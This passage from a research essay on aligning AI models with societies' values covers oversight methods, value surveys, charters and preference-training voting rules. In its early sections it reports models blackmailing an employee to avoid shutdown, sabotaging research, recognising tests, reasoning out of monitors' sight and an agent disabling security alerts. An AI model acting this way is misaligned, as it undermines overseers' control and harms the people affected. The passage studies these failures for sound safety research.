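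Another approach has two strong models argue opposite sides while a weaker judge decides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about a text that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, against 60 percent unaided, and weaker models acting as judges were right 76 percent of the time, against 48. The advantage may shrink as the gap in ability widens. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimated how often a supervisor would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger. In chess, a player with that lead would be expected to score about 91 percent. The estimated success rate was 52 percent in debate and no more than 14 percent in three other games.

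The questions in these debates had correct answers, but whether a daughter should give up her job to care for her father has no reference answer to check against, and two able debaters could probably each persuade a judge. People from the society concerned have to judge such answers, and a more capable model may argue so persuasively that they stop consulting their own views.

Developers already leave much of the checking to AI judges, which work quickly and without fatigue but make mistakes of their own. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave judges an answer that called melatonin generally safe for a ten-year-old, suggested trying it for a few weeks and did not mention a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when the same rule was part of OpenAI's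 Model Spec. Every model tested became more inconsistent as the number of rules increased, almost always because it became more lenient. Further training and clearer rules helped, but prompting the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help.

This matters to anyone who plans to adapt a charter to a country by adding local rules. Thirty new rules could make a judge apply the old ones less strictly, even if the wording of the old ones stays the same. The charter's owner should therefore retest the existing rules after each addition.

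Staff can also check a model's work by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this reasoning may become less informative because more capable models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is responding with tools that inspect a model's internal activity.

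### New situations outrun the training cases

A company can write example answers for a chatbot's common requests, but not for an agent that works for hours in other people's computer systems. OpenAI researchers make this point in a paper on training models to be beneficial. As AI is used for more kinds of work, training for every situation becomes harder, so a model that appears aligned in training and internal tests may not be aligned in actual use.

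*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the problem. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage a research project or frame someone for a crime.

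Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: the training meant to make Claude 4 helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have spread from training in other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap. They concluded that the gap was the main cause. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model used no tools. When the situation was unlike a chat, the model reverted to patterns from pretraining, and it seems to have treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. It misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

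*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If a situation resembles nothing in that later training, a different character may take over, possibly one of the many bad ones in science fiction.

Training on similar dilemmas helped only a little. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of them and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did the right thing. The rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell from 22 percent to 15 percent. Choosing transcripts by a reward model's scores worked even less well, probably because that model was no better than Claude at judging good behaviour in such situations. The researchers then had the assistant write its answers under extra instructions, such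 as to think carefully about its role and to be open about uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant acted as before but now discussed its ethical reasons. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3 percent, and training on a larger set (85 million tokens) cut it to about 1 percent.

A very different set of examples, in which the user has the dilemma and asks for advice, did equally well with only 3 million tokens. For instance, the security architect of a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act on a larger share of the network without human approval. Claude explains what the decision depends on, suggests ways to respond faster under the existing limit, and leaves the choice of limit to the people responsible for the grid. Nothing in the examples resembles a model threatening an employee, yet the training carried over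 to that case. The model trained on these examples also did best overall on a broader automated assessment.

The quality of the advice was essential. To make each example, Claude wrote a first answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of Anthropic's charter. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent. Leaving out an earlier step, which improved the users' questions, raised it only to 2 percent.

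Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text like that used in pretraining. Some of it consisted of invented blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about the charter. The rest was fiction about AIs that behave admirably, often in ordinary difficult conversations and with a narrator describing how the AI reaches a decision. A large, well-made collection of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models learned the charter's contents better from documents than from the same material presented as chat, perhaps because they acquire most of their knowledge from documents. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which added to it.

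Making the training data more varied also helped. The researchers took existing training chats, in which users made harmful requests, and added more varied system prompts, along with descriptions of tools that were no use for the request. Scores on the dilemma tests then improved faster, even though the model never had to use a tool.

Training on near copies of the test reduced misbehavior on the test without making the model behave much better elsewhere, so it mostly removed a warning sign. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. A government that publishes its test questions for local values should expect the same result if a company trains on them.

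Kutasov and colleagues point out most of their study's limits. They mainly used small and medium-sized models, and have no systematic evidence on how the methods work as models grow. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the dilemma tests, but those cover only a few scenarios. The methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. The values were Anthropic's own, set out at length in a charter, and nobody has shown that the method would work as well for a society that has never written down its values in such detail.

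Seven months later, in December 2026, Lindsey, at the same company, was more cautious, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who had to try many sets of examples, including several that looked sensible but barely worked. Their best results show that training can carry over to new situations, but Lindsey's assessment is a better guide to what usually happens.

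### From rules to reasons

If nobody can list every situation in advance, a developer can try to teach the model why its limits exist, so that it can work out how they apply in a new case. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that reasons change what a model learns from examples. In that study, models were trained on documents discussing a charter before they saw any example answers. Two models later trained on the same examples could adopt different values, depending on which charter they had read about. A model that has learned that an assistant avoids a subject out of respect for the bereaved may behave more tactfully at a funeral than one that has learned that the subject is bad for business.

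Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction. Its *Claude's Constitution* is written mainly for the model and describes a character more than a code of conduct. It uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts. Anthropic also concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

OpenAI's Model Spec moved the same way in October 2026. It now has five values at its centre: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, these principles were already in the document, and that the new arrangement is meant to explain why the model should act as it does. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules on style, on the grounds that a good style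 depends on the user's language, culture and preferences, and added a principle on following relevant social norms. (The section on who sets the limits covers its separate policy on localization.)

The new text tries to avoid two errors. In one, the model follows only the literal instruction, which makes it least useful when the user has overlooked something. In the other, it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and takes over a choice that belongs to the user. If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT may point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. When someone compares job offers, GPT can take into account their earlier remark about wanting predictable hours, as long as it mentions the assumption and lets them correct it.

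How much has changed is debatable. thezvi thinks the five values are still principles and rules of action, and that the contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, grown. thezvi also says that many of the new examples have answers that several principles support, so they teach little about cases where principles conflict. The fixed prohibitions remain. CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledges current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, and is looking for training methods that would help them internalize it.

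Rules still have some advantages over reasons. An official can much more easily check whether a model ever gives instructions for making a nerve agent than whether it shows good judgement about grief. Reasons also reflect more of their author's outlook than rules do. Two societies may agree that an assistant should not encourage a teenager to leave home, one to keep the teenager safe and the other out of respect for parents. Neither would accept the other's explanation, and a model that learned only one explanation might treat a violent home in a way the other society would find shocking. A sensible charter would keep firm rules for the few things that must never happen and, for the rest, give reasons that each society could revise.

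A model's judgement in new cases needs more testing than its obedience to a rule, yet OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 reports that the company's newest models show more signs of recognising when they are being tested. The tests still have some value, because models that scored better in them also tended to do better in real use. OpenAI also found that models which often reason about what a test is meant to measure respected warnings more often, not less, in real use than in comparable tests.

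### Values may become more settled with scale

A model that answered moral questions at random would be unreliable, but it would have no fixed outlook to correct. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested whether larger models have more of an outlook by having models choose many times between pairs of outcomes. The more capable the model, the better its choices fitted a single scale of value. On such a scale, for example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. More capable models' choices also showed more resistance to having their values changed later.

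No developer would have chosen some of these values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States, though its answer to a direct question might contradict this ranking. If larger models have more consistent values, a society has more reason to examine a model's values before adopting it, because a bias that appears in one answer will probably affect many others.

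The experiment made models choose every time, even when they would normally decline to rank one country's people above another's. Enough forced choices will yield a ranking, whether or not it affects anything the model does for its users. Consistent preferences can also be changed. Mazeika and colleagues themselves retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and it became less politically biased. Li and colleagues' experiment also shows that a set of documents can change which values the same examples produce.

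A model's stated values also don't always belong to one stable character. Kutasov and colleagues got different answers depending on whether they asked the model what Claude thinks or what "you" think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, one of the stronger models of its time. So it is fairly well established that models' choices become more consistent with scale, but much less well established that the values behind those choices become hard to change.

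### Limits can lag behind growth

A limit on a model's dangerous skills can work as intended and still leave the model more dangerous than its predecessor. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish it as an open-weight model. Because Moonshot could not rely on filters once the weights were public, it tried to leave some of the dangerous skills out of the model itself.

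Moonshot AI found material on cyberattacks in the text it used in the middle stage of training and in its reinforcement learning tasks, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It removed the material from both and kept general coding. It also trained a similar version with the material left in. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the version with the material scored 90.5 percent on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 81 percent for the version without it.

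The previous model had scored 33 percent, as The Next Web reported. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points, and the removal cut that rise by 9.5 points, about a sixth. This was a real effect, since the released model failed twice as many of the tasks as the unrestricted version would have. But a model that can write and debug complex software can also work out a good deal about how to break it, so Moonshot would probably have had to damage the model's ordinary coding ability to bring the score down to the old level.

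Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit depends on what the most capable models can do, so it rises whenever they improve. But a hospital running ten-year-old software is concerned with what an attacker can do to it now. Moonshot replies that open models also help organisations find and repair flaws in their own systems, including old ones that few people examine. That is true, but only some hospitals have staff who could do this. To protect hospitals, a regulator would need to set the limit at a fixed score or require that defenders get access first.

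This example covers only one company and one skill, but it shows that a limit has to be judged against the growth in capability it is meant to contain. The same removal would have counted as a clear reduction in risk if the model had not improved.

### What gets easier

Capability also removes some old problems. Many failures of early assistants were failures of understanding: the model missed a negation, ignored half of the request, or took a joke literally. A model that misunderstands its charter can't follow it, however good its training. (Whether more capable models also fit other cultures better is a question for the section on measurement.)

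More capable models can also use context in ways that a fixed rule could not specify. In an example from the Model Spec that thezvi quotes, a user asks GPT to order chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation in their email mentions a severe peanut allergy. Ignoring the allergy would be dangerous, but telling a new restaurant about it without asking would disclose private medical information. The Spec recommends asking the user whether to add a note. To do this, a model has to connect the old email to the new order, know what is in the dish, and recognise that an allergy is private. A weaker model would need a separate rule for every combination of food and illness.

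Strong models still misread instructions, and the results are more serious. OpenAI describes an agent that was told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent interpreted the instruction as also covering automatic notifications, so it switched off security alerts.

Capable models can also help align other models. In Kutasov and colleagues' work, Claude wrote the dilemmas, the advice and the stories, and the researchers expected newer models to need fewer rounds of rewriting. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 also did the research, looking for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, and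 used the scores to improve the method. The best methods reduced the failures while largely preserving the model's abilities, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse on the same benchmarks. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start did not improve the agents' results.

These failures were suitable because public benchmarks could measure them. Chen and colleagues contrast them with problems where fallible people have to judge success, and where an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed. An agent that uses benchmark scores to improve its methods will also exploit any flaws in the benchmark, so Chen and colleagues tested the results on a second benchmark and in long simulated conversations. For a society that wants models to respect its values, training may soon take little effort,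 but the agents would still need a sound measure of what its people value, and a second measure that they had not used in training.

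## Finding out what a society values

To fit a model to a society, a developer needs some record of what its people value. This can come from surveys, exercises in which the public proposes or debates principles, or a country's constitutional tradition. All three leave some disagreement unresolved, so the developer also needs a rule for combining people's views to decide how the model should behave.

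### What surveys record

The Integrated Values Survey combines the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, two long-running projects that share many questions. It covers 156,658 respondents in 92 countries, about 1,700 per country on average. In each country, a national team draws a sample meant to represent all resident adults, and interviewers usually question them face to face. The survey therefore includes people who never go online, whom a company would miss if it studied only its own users.

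Respondents choose from fixed answers. For example, they say whether most people can be trusted, rate on a ten-point scale how far divorce can be justified, and indicate how strongly they agree or disagree that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. Because everyone has the same options, researchers can compare countries, track one country over decades, and compare a model's answers with the public's.

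Fixed answers also leave out most of what an assistant would need to know. In the case of the woman wondering whether to give up her job and look after her father, everyone in her country might strongly agree with the item about long-term care. An assistant still would not know whether the duty falls on her or her brother, or whether paying a carer would fulfil it. This may be one reason questionnaire answers were such weak predictors in Yao and colleagues' study. Some respondents also give the answer they think is respectable or safe.

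National samples are too small to describe minorities well. With 1,700 respondents, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points if the sample behaves like a simple random one. A minority of 5 percent would have about 85 respondents in that sample, and the margin for them is about 11 points. A researcher could not reliably tell whether such a community was evenly divided on a question or 60 percent in favour.

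A general values survey also records people's views about life, which can differ from how they want an AI system to behave. Someone who believes divorce is never justified may still want an assistant to explain divorce law without comment. Researchers therefore have to ask people what they want from an assistant.

### A charter written from public votes

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked the American public for principles, turned the results into a charter and trained a model on it. They recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without this restriction had produced poor data.

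Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples of useful ones. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add any, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderators then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, abuse, unintelligible entries and requests that a charter could not fulfil. For instance, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the chatbot had no way to do so. An agent with email access could report it, so anyone repeating the exercise today would have to ask the public whether it should.

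To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants by their voting patterns into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The score for a statement s multiplies the estimated share of each group g that agrees with it:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), taken over all groups g

Suppose 95 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 79 percent of all participants agree with it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. Statements that one group dislikes therefore score low even when most people support them.

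The charter Anthropic was already using contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement with 85 percent support in both groups would have just missed. Matching the number of ideas made the two charters easier to compare, but the public had no part in choosing that number. Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction for comparing answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

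*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. The scoring partly meets this objection, since a large group can't get a statement adopted over a smaller group's opposition. But it protects only the groups that the software finds. If the software found two groups, a religious community that made up 3 percent of the participants would be part of one of them, and its objections would barely affect the score.

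About half the ideas in the public charter also appeared in Anthropic's. The public charter put more weight on objectivity, impartiality, and making answers accessible to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often listed things to avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each charter and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. They rated the model trained on Anthropic's charter slightly better on harmlessness, though the difference was barely statistically significant. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's charter showed less bias in all nine categories. It was also more likely to answer contentious questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing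 was faked, it explained why scientists agree the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

On political questions, however, the public's model matched Americans' opinions less closely than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the model was doing what the public had asked, since people with firm political views can still want an impartial assistant. A test of how closely a model's opinions match the public's would then give the model a lower score for being impartial.

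The charter did not say what to do when its principles conflict, and the researchers had no direct measure of how well the model followed it. They also showed participants no examples of a model's behaviour, and later thought that examples would have helped people see what an abstract principle leads to.

### Rules inferred from examples

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise that began by showing example requests to about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. The requests were on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each request, participants ranked four answers and explained their ranking. Participants had to be able to read English, which excluded most people in many of the countries.

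OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to its charter, the Model Spec, and compared the results with the participants' rankings. The model and the participants agreed about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Societies differ a good deal on these subjects, so a government worried about one of them can take little reassurance from a high average. The figure also depends on how one model interpreted the charter, and OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation.

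OpenAI tried two ways of using the rankings to reword the charter. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes and tested whether they improved the match. In the other, a researcher read the participants' explanations and drafted changes. From one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method had missed. But no researcher could read a million people's explanations that closely.

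OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals and made the final decisions, adopting some, postponing some and rejecting others. They weighed risks that participants had no reason to consider when judging a single answer, such as large-scale political persuasion. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so it could not be sure that the new wording expressed what they had meant.

### An assembly that deliberates

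In both exercises, people gave their views without discussing them with each other. At a citizens' assembly, a small group chosen partly by lot hears from experts and debates before deciding. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, reports on one held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025.

The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, and 734 answered a questionnaire about AI. Of these, 177 were willing to give up four days for the assembly. The volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right. To correct for this, the organisers drew 40 members by a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and politics. The lottery could not correct for the nine in ten people who never replied. The organisers suspect that some of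 those felt they knew too little about AI.

On the first weekend, the members heard from experts and two members of parliament and sorted their concerns into eight clusters. On the second, they narrowed these to five issues and agreed on 20 proposals, editing the wording together on a large screen.

The questionnaire and the assembly produced different kinds of information. In the questionnaire, 90 percent of respondents thought an AI system should always make clear that it is a machine, and 57 percent trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 percent for technology companies. The assembly called for a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. Its members also opposed letting AI make decisions for them and wanted to choose whether to use it at all.

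Most of these proposals are addressed to government and society and don't specify how a model should answer a question. A developer could draw a principle from the members' slogan, "AI, good servant, bad master", but would still have to decide what a good servant does when the woman asks it to choose between her job and her father.

Deliberation can also change the views it is meant to discover. On average, members reported a more favourable opinion of AI by the end. This may be because they had learned more, but the hosts had an interest in the outcome. The EPFL AI Center organised the assembly and helped to pay for it, and one of its professors gave the introductory talk. One of the resulting proposals is for lasting funding for research at EPFL and other universities, and for Apertus, a language model that EPFL helps to build. Members gave the EPFL team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but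 they had no way to compare its choice of speakers with another organiser's.

### The Swiss AI Charter

Apertus is an openly published model from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its developers began with constitutional tradition, drawing on values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism, multilingualism and respect for cultural diversity to write the Swiss AI Charter (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*). During training, AI judges used the charter to score answers on controversial subjects.

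A constitution has some advantages over a poll. People have debated it in public, often for generations, and it usually protects minorities from the majority's current wishes. A small team can also work from it without recruiting thousands of participants. But a constitution mostly sets out how a state must be organised and how it must treat people. Somebody has to interpret it to turn a principle such as federalism into a rule for chatbots, and the interpretation may reflect that person's values as much as the country's. Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, says in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* that the charter "reflects our current view" of how AI models should behave.

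The charter has 11 articles, each with three to nine clauses. They cover:

1. response quality
2. standards of knowledge and reasoning
3. respectful communication
4. preventing harm
5. resolving value conflicts
6. the limits of professional competence
7. collective decision-making
8. autonomy and personal boundaries
9. long-term thinking and sustainability
10. human agency
11. the AI's identity and limits

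Article 10, for example, requires that humans keep ultimate control. It forbids the AI to develop interests of its own, such as self-preservation, and instructs it to avoid making people unhealthily dependent on it.

To check the charter against public opinion, Hernández-Cano and colleagues surveyed 163 Swiss residents, recruited through an online panel and a university laboratory. About 88 percent passed an attention check, and the results include only their answers. Respondents read each article in full and said how far a chatbot should follow it, from "always" to "definitely not". The reported average agreement, leaving out neutral answers, is 97.3 percent, but the rates for the 11 articles average 96.4 percent. Counting neutral answers, about 91 percent of all answers were favourable. Opposition was rare by any of these measures. Agreement was lowest, at 92.6 percent, for the article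 on professional competence, which lets a chatbot educate people but not give licensed advice.

These results don't show that the principles are distinctively Swiss. Nobody asked people in Austria or Brazil the same questions, and probably few people anywhere would oppose accurate answers or courtesy. The American participants in Collective Constitutional AI asked for much the same things. In a second task, Swiss respondents ranked the articles by importance and put knowledge and reasoning well ahead of the rest. Collective decision-making, which has perhaps the clearest link to Swiss political tradition, ranked among the lowest. When members of the EPFL assembly gave examples of Swiss values, they listed neutrality, humanitarianism, democracy, peace and diplomacy, none of which appears in the title of an article.

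Agreement on broad principles doesn't settle hard cases either. Suppose the woman in the distant city asks Apertus what she should do about her father. The article on autonomy supports leaving the choice to her, the one on preventing harm supports considering her father's safety, and the one on collective decisions supports involving her brother. A respondent could approve of all three and still object strongly to the answer. Under the article on value conflicts, the model should handle such trade-offs openly, but the article doesn't specify which consideration should prevail. Respondents also ranked that article among the least important.

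A more informative survey would offer people competing answers to the same hard question and include respondents from other countries. It could also test rival principles, such as one that gives more weight to family duty than to personal choice. If the Swiss preferred one answer and their neighbours another, the survey would have found a point on which the charter could be adapted.

The developers said they planned to open the charter to wider public revision. Apertus 1.5, released in 2026, still relies on the charter published with the first version. EPFL's announcement, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), presents new abilities, such as understanding images and audio, but does not mention the charter. The technical report, also titled *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), describes two changes: a test of how well answers follow the charter, and a final stage of charter training. Only the smaller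 of the two released models received this final training.

Much of what the charter test measures seems to be ordinary good behaviour, which a developer could get without consulting any Swiss tradition. The final training stage raised the smaller model's charter score by 9.9 points, but an earlier stage, in which a Chinese model judged answers only on how helpful they were, had already raised it by 22.5 points, though later gains may be harder to make.

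### Majorities, points and preference training

Suppose a developer does ask people to choose between specific answers. The woman's question has three possible answers: she moves home (A), her father comes to live with her (B), or she keeps her job and pays for a carer (C). Of every hundred people, 60 rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

A majority vote picks A, the first choice of 60 people. A also wins every head-to-head contest, beating both B and C by 60 to 40. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner.

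A Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last. A gets 60 × 2 = 120 points and C gets 40. B wins with 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 points because nobody ranks it last.

If the developer leaves out C, first place is worth one point and second place none. A gets 60 points and B gets 40, so A wins. Removing C reverses the result, even though C had no chance of winning and nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

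Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference training puts answers in the same order as a Borda count. The reward model gives each answer a score u, and training usually assumes that the scores determine how often people prefer one answer to another:

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded comparisons. If labelers compare every pair equally often, the best fit makes each answer's predicted average win rate match its actual one. In the example, A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with B and 60 percent with C, an average of 60 percent. B wins 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, an average of 70 percent. C averages 20 percent. These averages are proportional to the Borda points, so B gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that about 58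 percent of people prefer B to A, but only 40 percent actually do.

The choice of candidate answers can therefore affect what a model learns, even if the developer polls the right people and records their views correctly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labelers can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If 21 of the 60 people who prefer A pretended to like B least, B would fall to 119 points and A would win.

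Preference training also doesn't measure how much people care. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of whom come from well-off families. The well-off users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves the majority a little reading, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford college. The comparisons record which answer each person preferred, but not that the grant mattered far more to the poorer students. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has.

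The match with a Borda count depends on some assumptions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that preference training follows pairwise majorities instead if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Under other conditions, the results are worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof about reward models that score answers by adding up weighted features, such as length or politeness. These models can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other. This can happen when the weights are adjusted to fit the rest of the data.

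A developer can find out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues had their reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They tested it on data in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the model had no information about which was which. The ranges were wider when the two sets were combined. Ranking answers by the low end of their ranges also made the reward model less likely to score a jailbroken answer above a safe one. A standard reward model did so for 25 percent of the jailbreak prompts, and the best version of the new method did so for 13 percent. Judgements of helpfulness became only slightly less accurate.

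Keeping minority votes in the training data can help too. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, used 366 questions about Indonesian values, each answered by five citizens. Training a model on all five answers to each question, instead of only the most popular one, raised its accuracy from 65.1 to 68.9 percent. Part of the gain may come from the fivefold increase in training examples.

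### Protecting the worst-off group

Developers can use a voting rule other than the Borda count. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, show how to change the formula that training minimises so that the result matches a different rule. No rule has every desirable property, but developers can choose one and defend their choice. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes aligning a model with groups in proportion to their size, much as distributional pluralism requires.

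*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead aims to do as well as possible for whichever group the model serves worst. The paper first proves that a single reward model must fall short for some groups when preferences differ. The guaranteed shortfall is larger for groups with more distinctive preferences and for groups that make up less of the data. In one experiment, a majority wanted film reviews with a positive tone and a minority wanted short ones. A model trained in the standard way wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short.

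Their method doesn't require knowing in advance who belongs to which group. It alternates between estimating which people have similar preferences and fitting a separate reward model to each group. It then trains the language model to raise the lowest average score among the groups, with the usual penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

To apply this to the woman's question, suppose a first choice is worth 2 to a person, a second choice 1 and a last choice nothing. Answer A gives the 60 people 2 each and the 40 people nothing. Answer B gives the 60 people 1 each and the 40 people 2 each. B is better for the worse-off group, and this is still true if the developer leaves out C, as long as the numbers measure how much each answer is worth to people, not just how they rank it.

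| Rule | Choice among A, B and C | Choice if C is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | A |
| Borda count, as in standard preference training | B | A |
| Proportional to group size | A in 60% of conversations, B in 40% | The same |
| Best for the worst-off group, giving everyone the same answer | B | B |

If the model is allowed to vary its answer, it can do even better for the worse-off group by giving A in a third of conversations and B in the rest. Both groups then average 1.33.

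The method has practical drawbacks. *MPO* (2025) notes that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable, and that training several reward models takes a lot of computation. The scores also have to mean the same thing for every group, which preference comparisons alone can't ensure. If one group's reward model happens to give lower scores, the method will favour that group even if the language model serves it no worse than the others.

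Group size has no effect on the outcome, either. B would still win if 99 people out of 100 preferred A and one preferred B. That may be right when the one person is a student who can't afford college without a grant, but the method would give the same protection to a small group that wanted help arranging bribes. A developer who uses it therefore has to decide beforehand which preferences count and how small a group can be before the method stops treating it separately. The section on who sets the limits discusses whether majorities should prevail.

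## Measuring how far a model's values are from a society's

Once a developer has a record of a society's values, it can test how closely a model matches them. Researchers ask the model questions about values, score its answers and compare the scores with a population's. The arithmetic is simple, but it is much harder to show that the scores reflect the model rather than how the questions were asked.

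### From answers to a distance

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, used a typical version of the procedure to check whether training had moved a model towards a country's values. They gave the model 100 dilemmas on each of several cultural dimensions, such as how far a society rewards good performance. A second model scored each answer from 1 to 7, and the average of the 100 scores gave the model's position on that dimension. To compare the model with a country, they used the mean absolute error (MAE):

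MAE = (1/K) × Σ |m_k − s_k|, summed over all K dimensions

Here m_k is the model's average score on dimension k, and s_k is the society's. An MAE of zero means the two scores match on every dimension.

Take three invented dimensions:

| Dimension | Society | Model | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to family | 5.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Respect for authority | 4.4 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Planning ahead | 4.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

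The errors add up to 4.2, so the MAE is 4.2 / 3 = 1.4. That number is hard to interpret without a comparison. If a neighbouring country scores 5.2, 4.1 and 4.5, its MAE from this society is 0.3, so the model is more than four times as far from the society as that country is.

The average also doesn't show where the errors are. Most of this model's error comes from family duty, which would matter a great deal to the woman deciding whether to move home and care for her father. A model that was wrong by 1.4 on every dimension would have the same MAE but give her quite different advice.

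A model can do well on this measure without reflecting the society at all. One that scored 4, the middle of the scale, on everything would have errors of 1.6, 0.4 and 0.7, and an MAE of 0.9, which is lower than that of the model in the table. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a similar pattern in real models. When they were asked to represent different countries, their results for all the countries were close together near the middle of nearly every scale. The study therefore also measures how much a model's portrait of a country differs from its portrait of the average country.

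### GLOBE and its dilemmas

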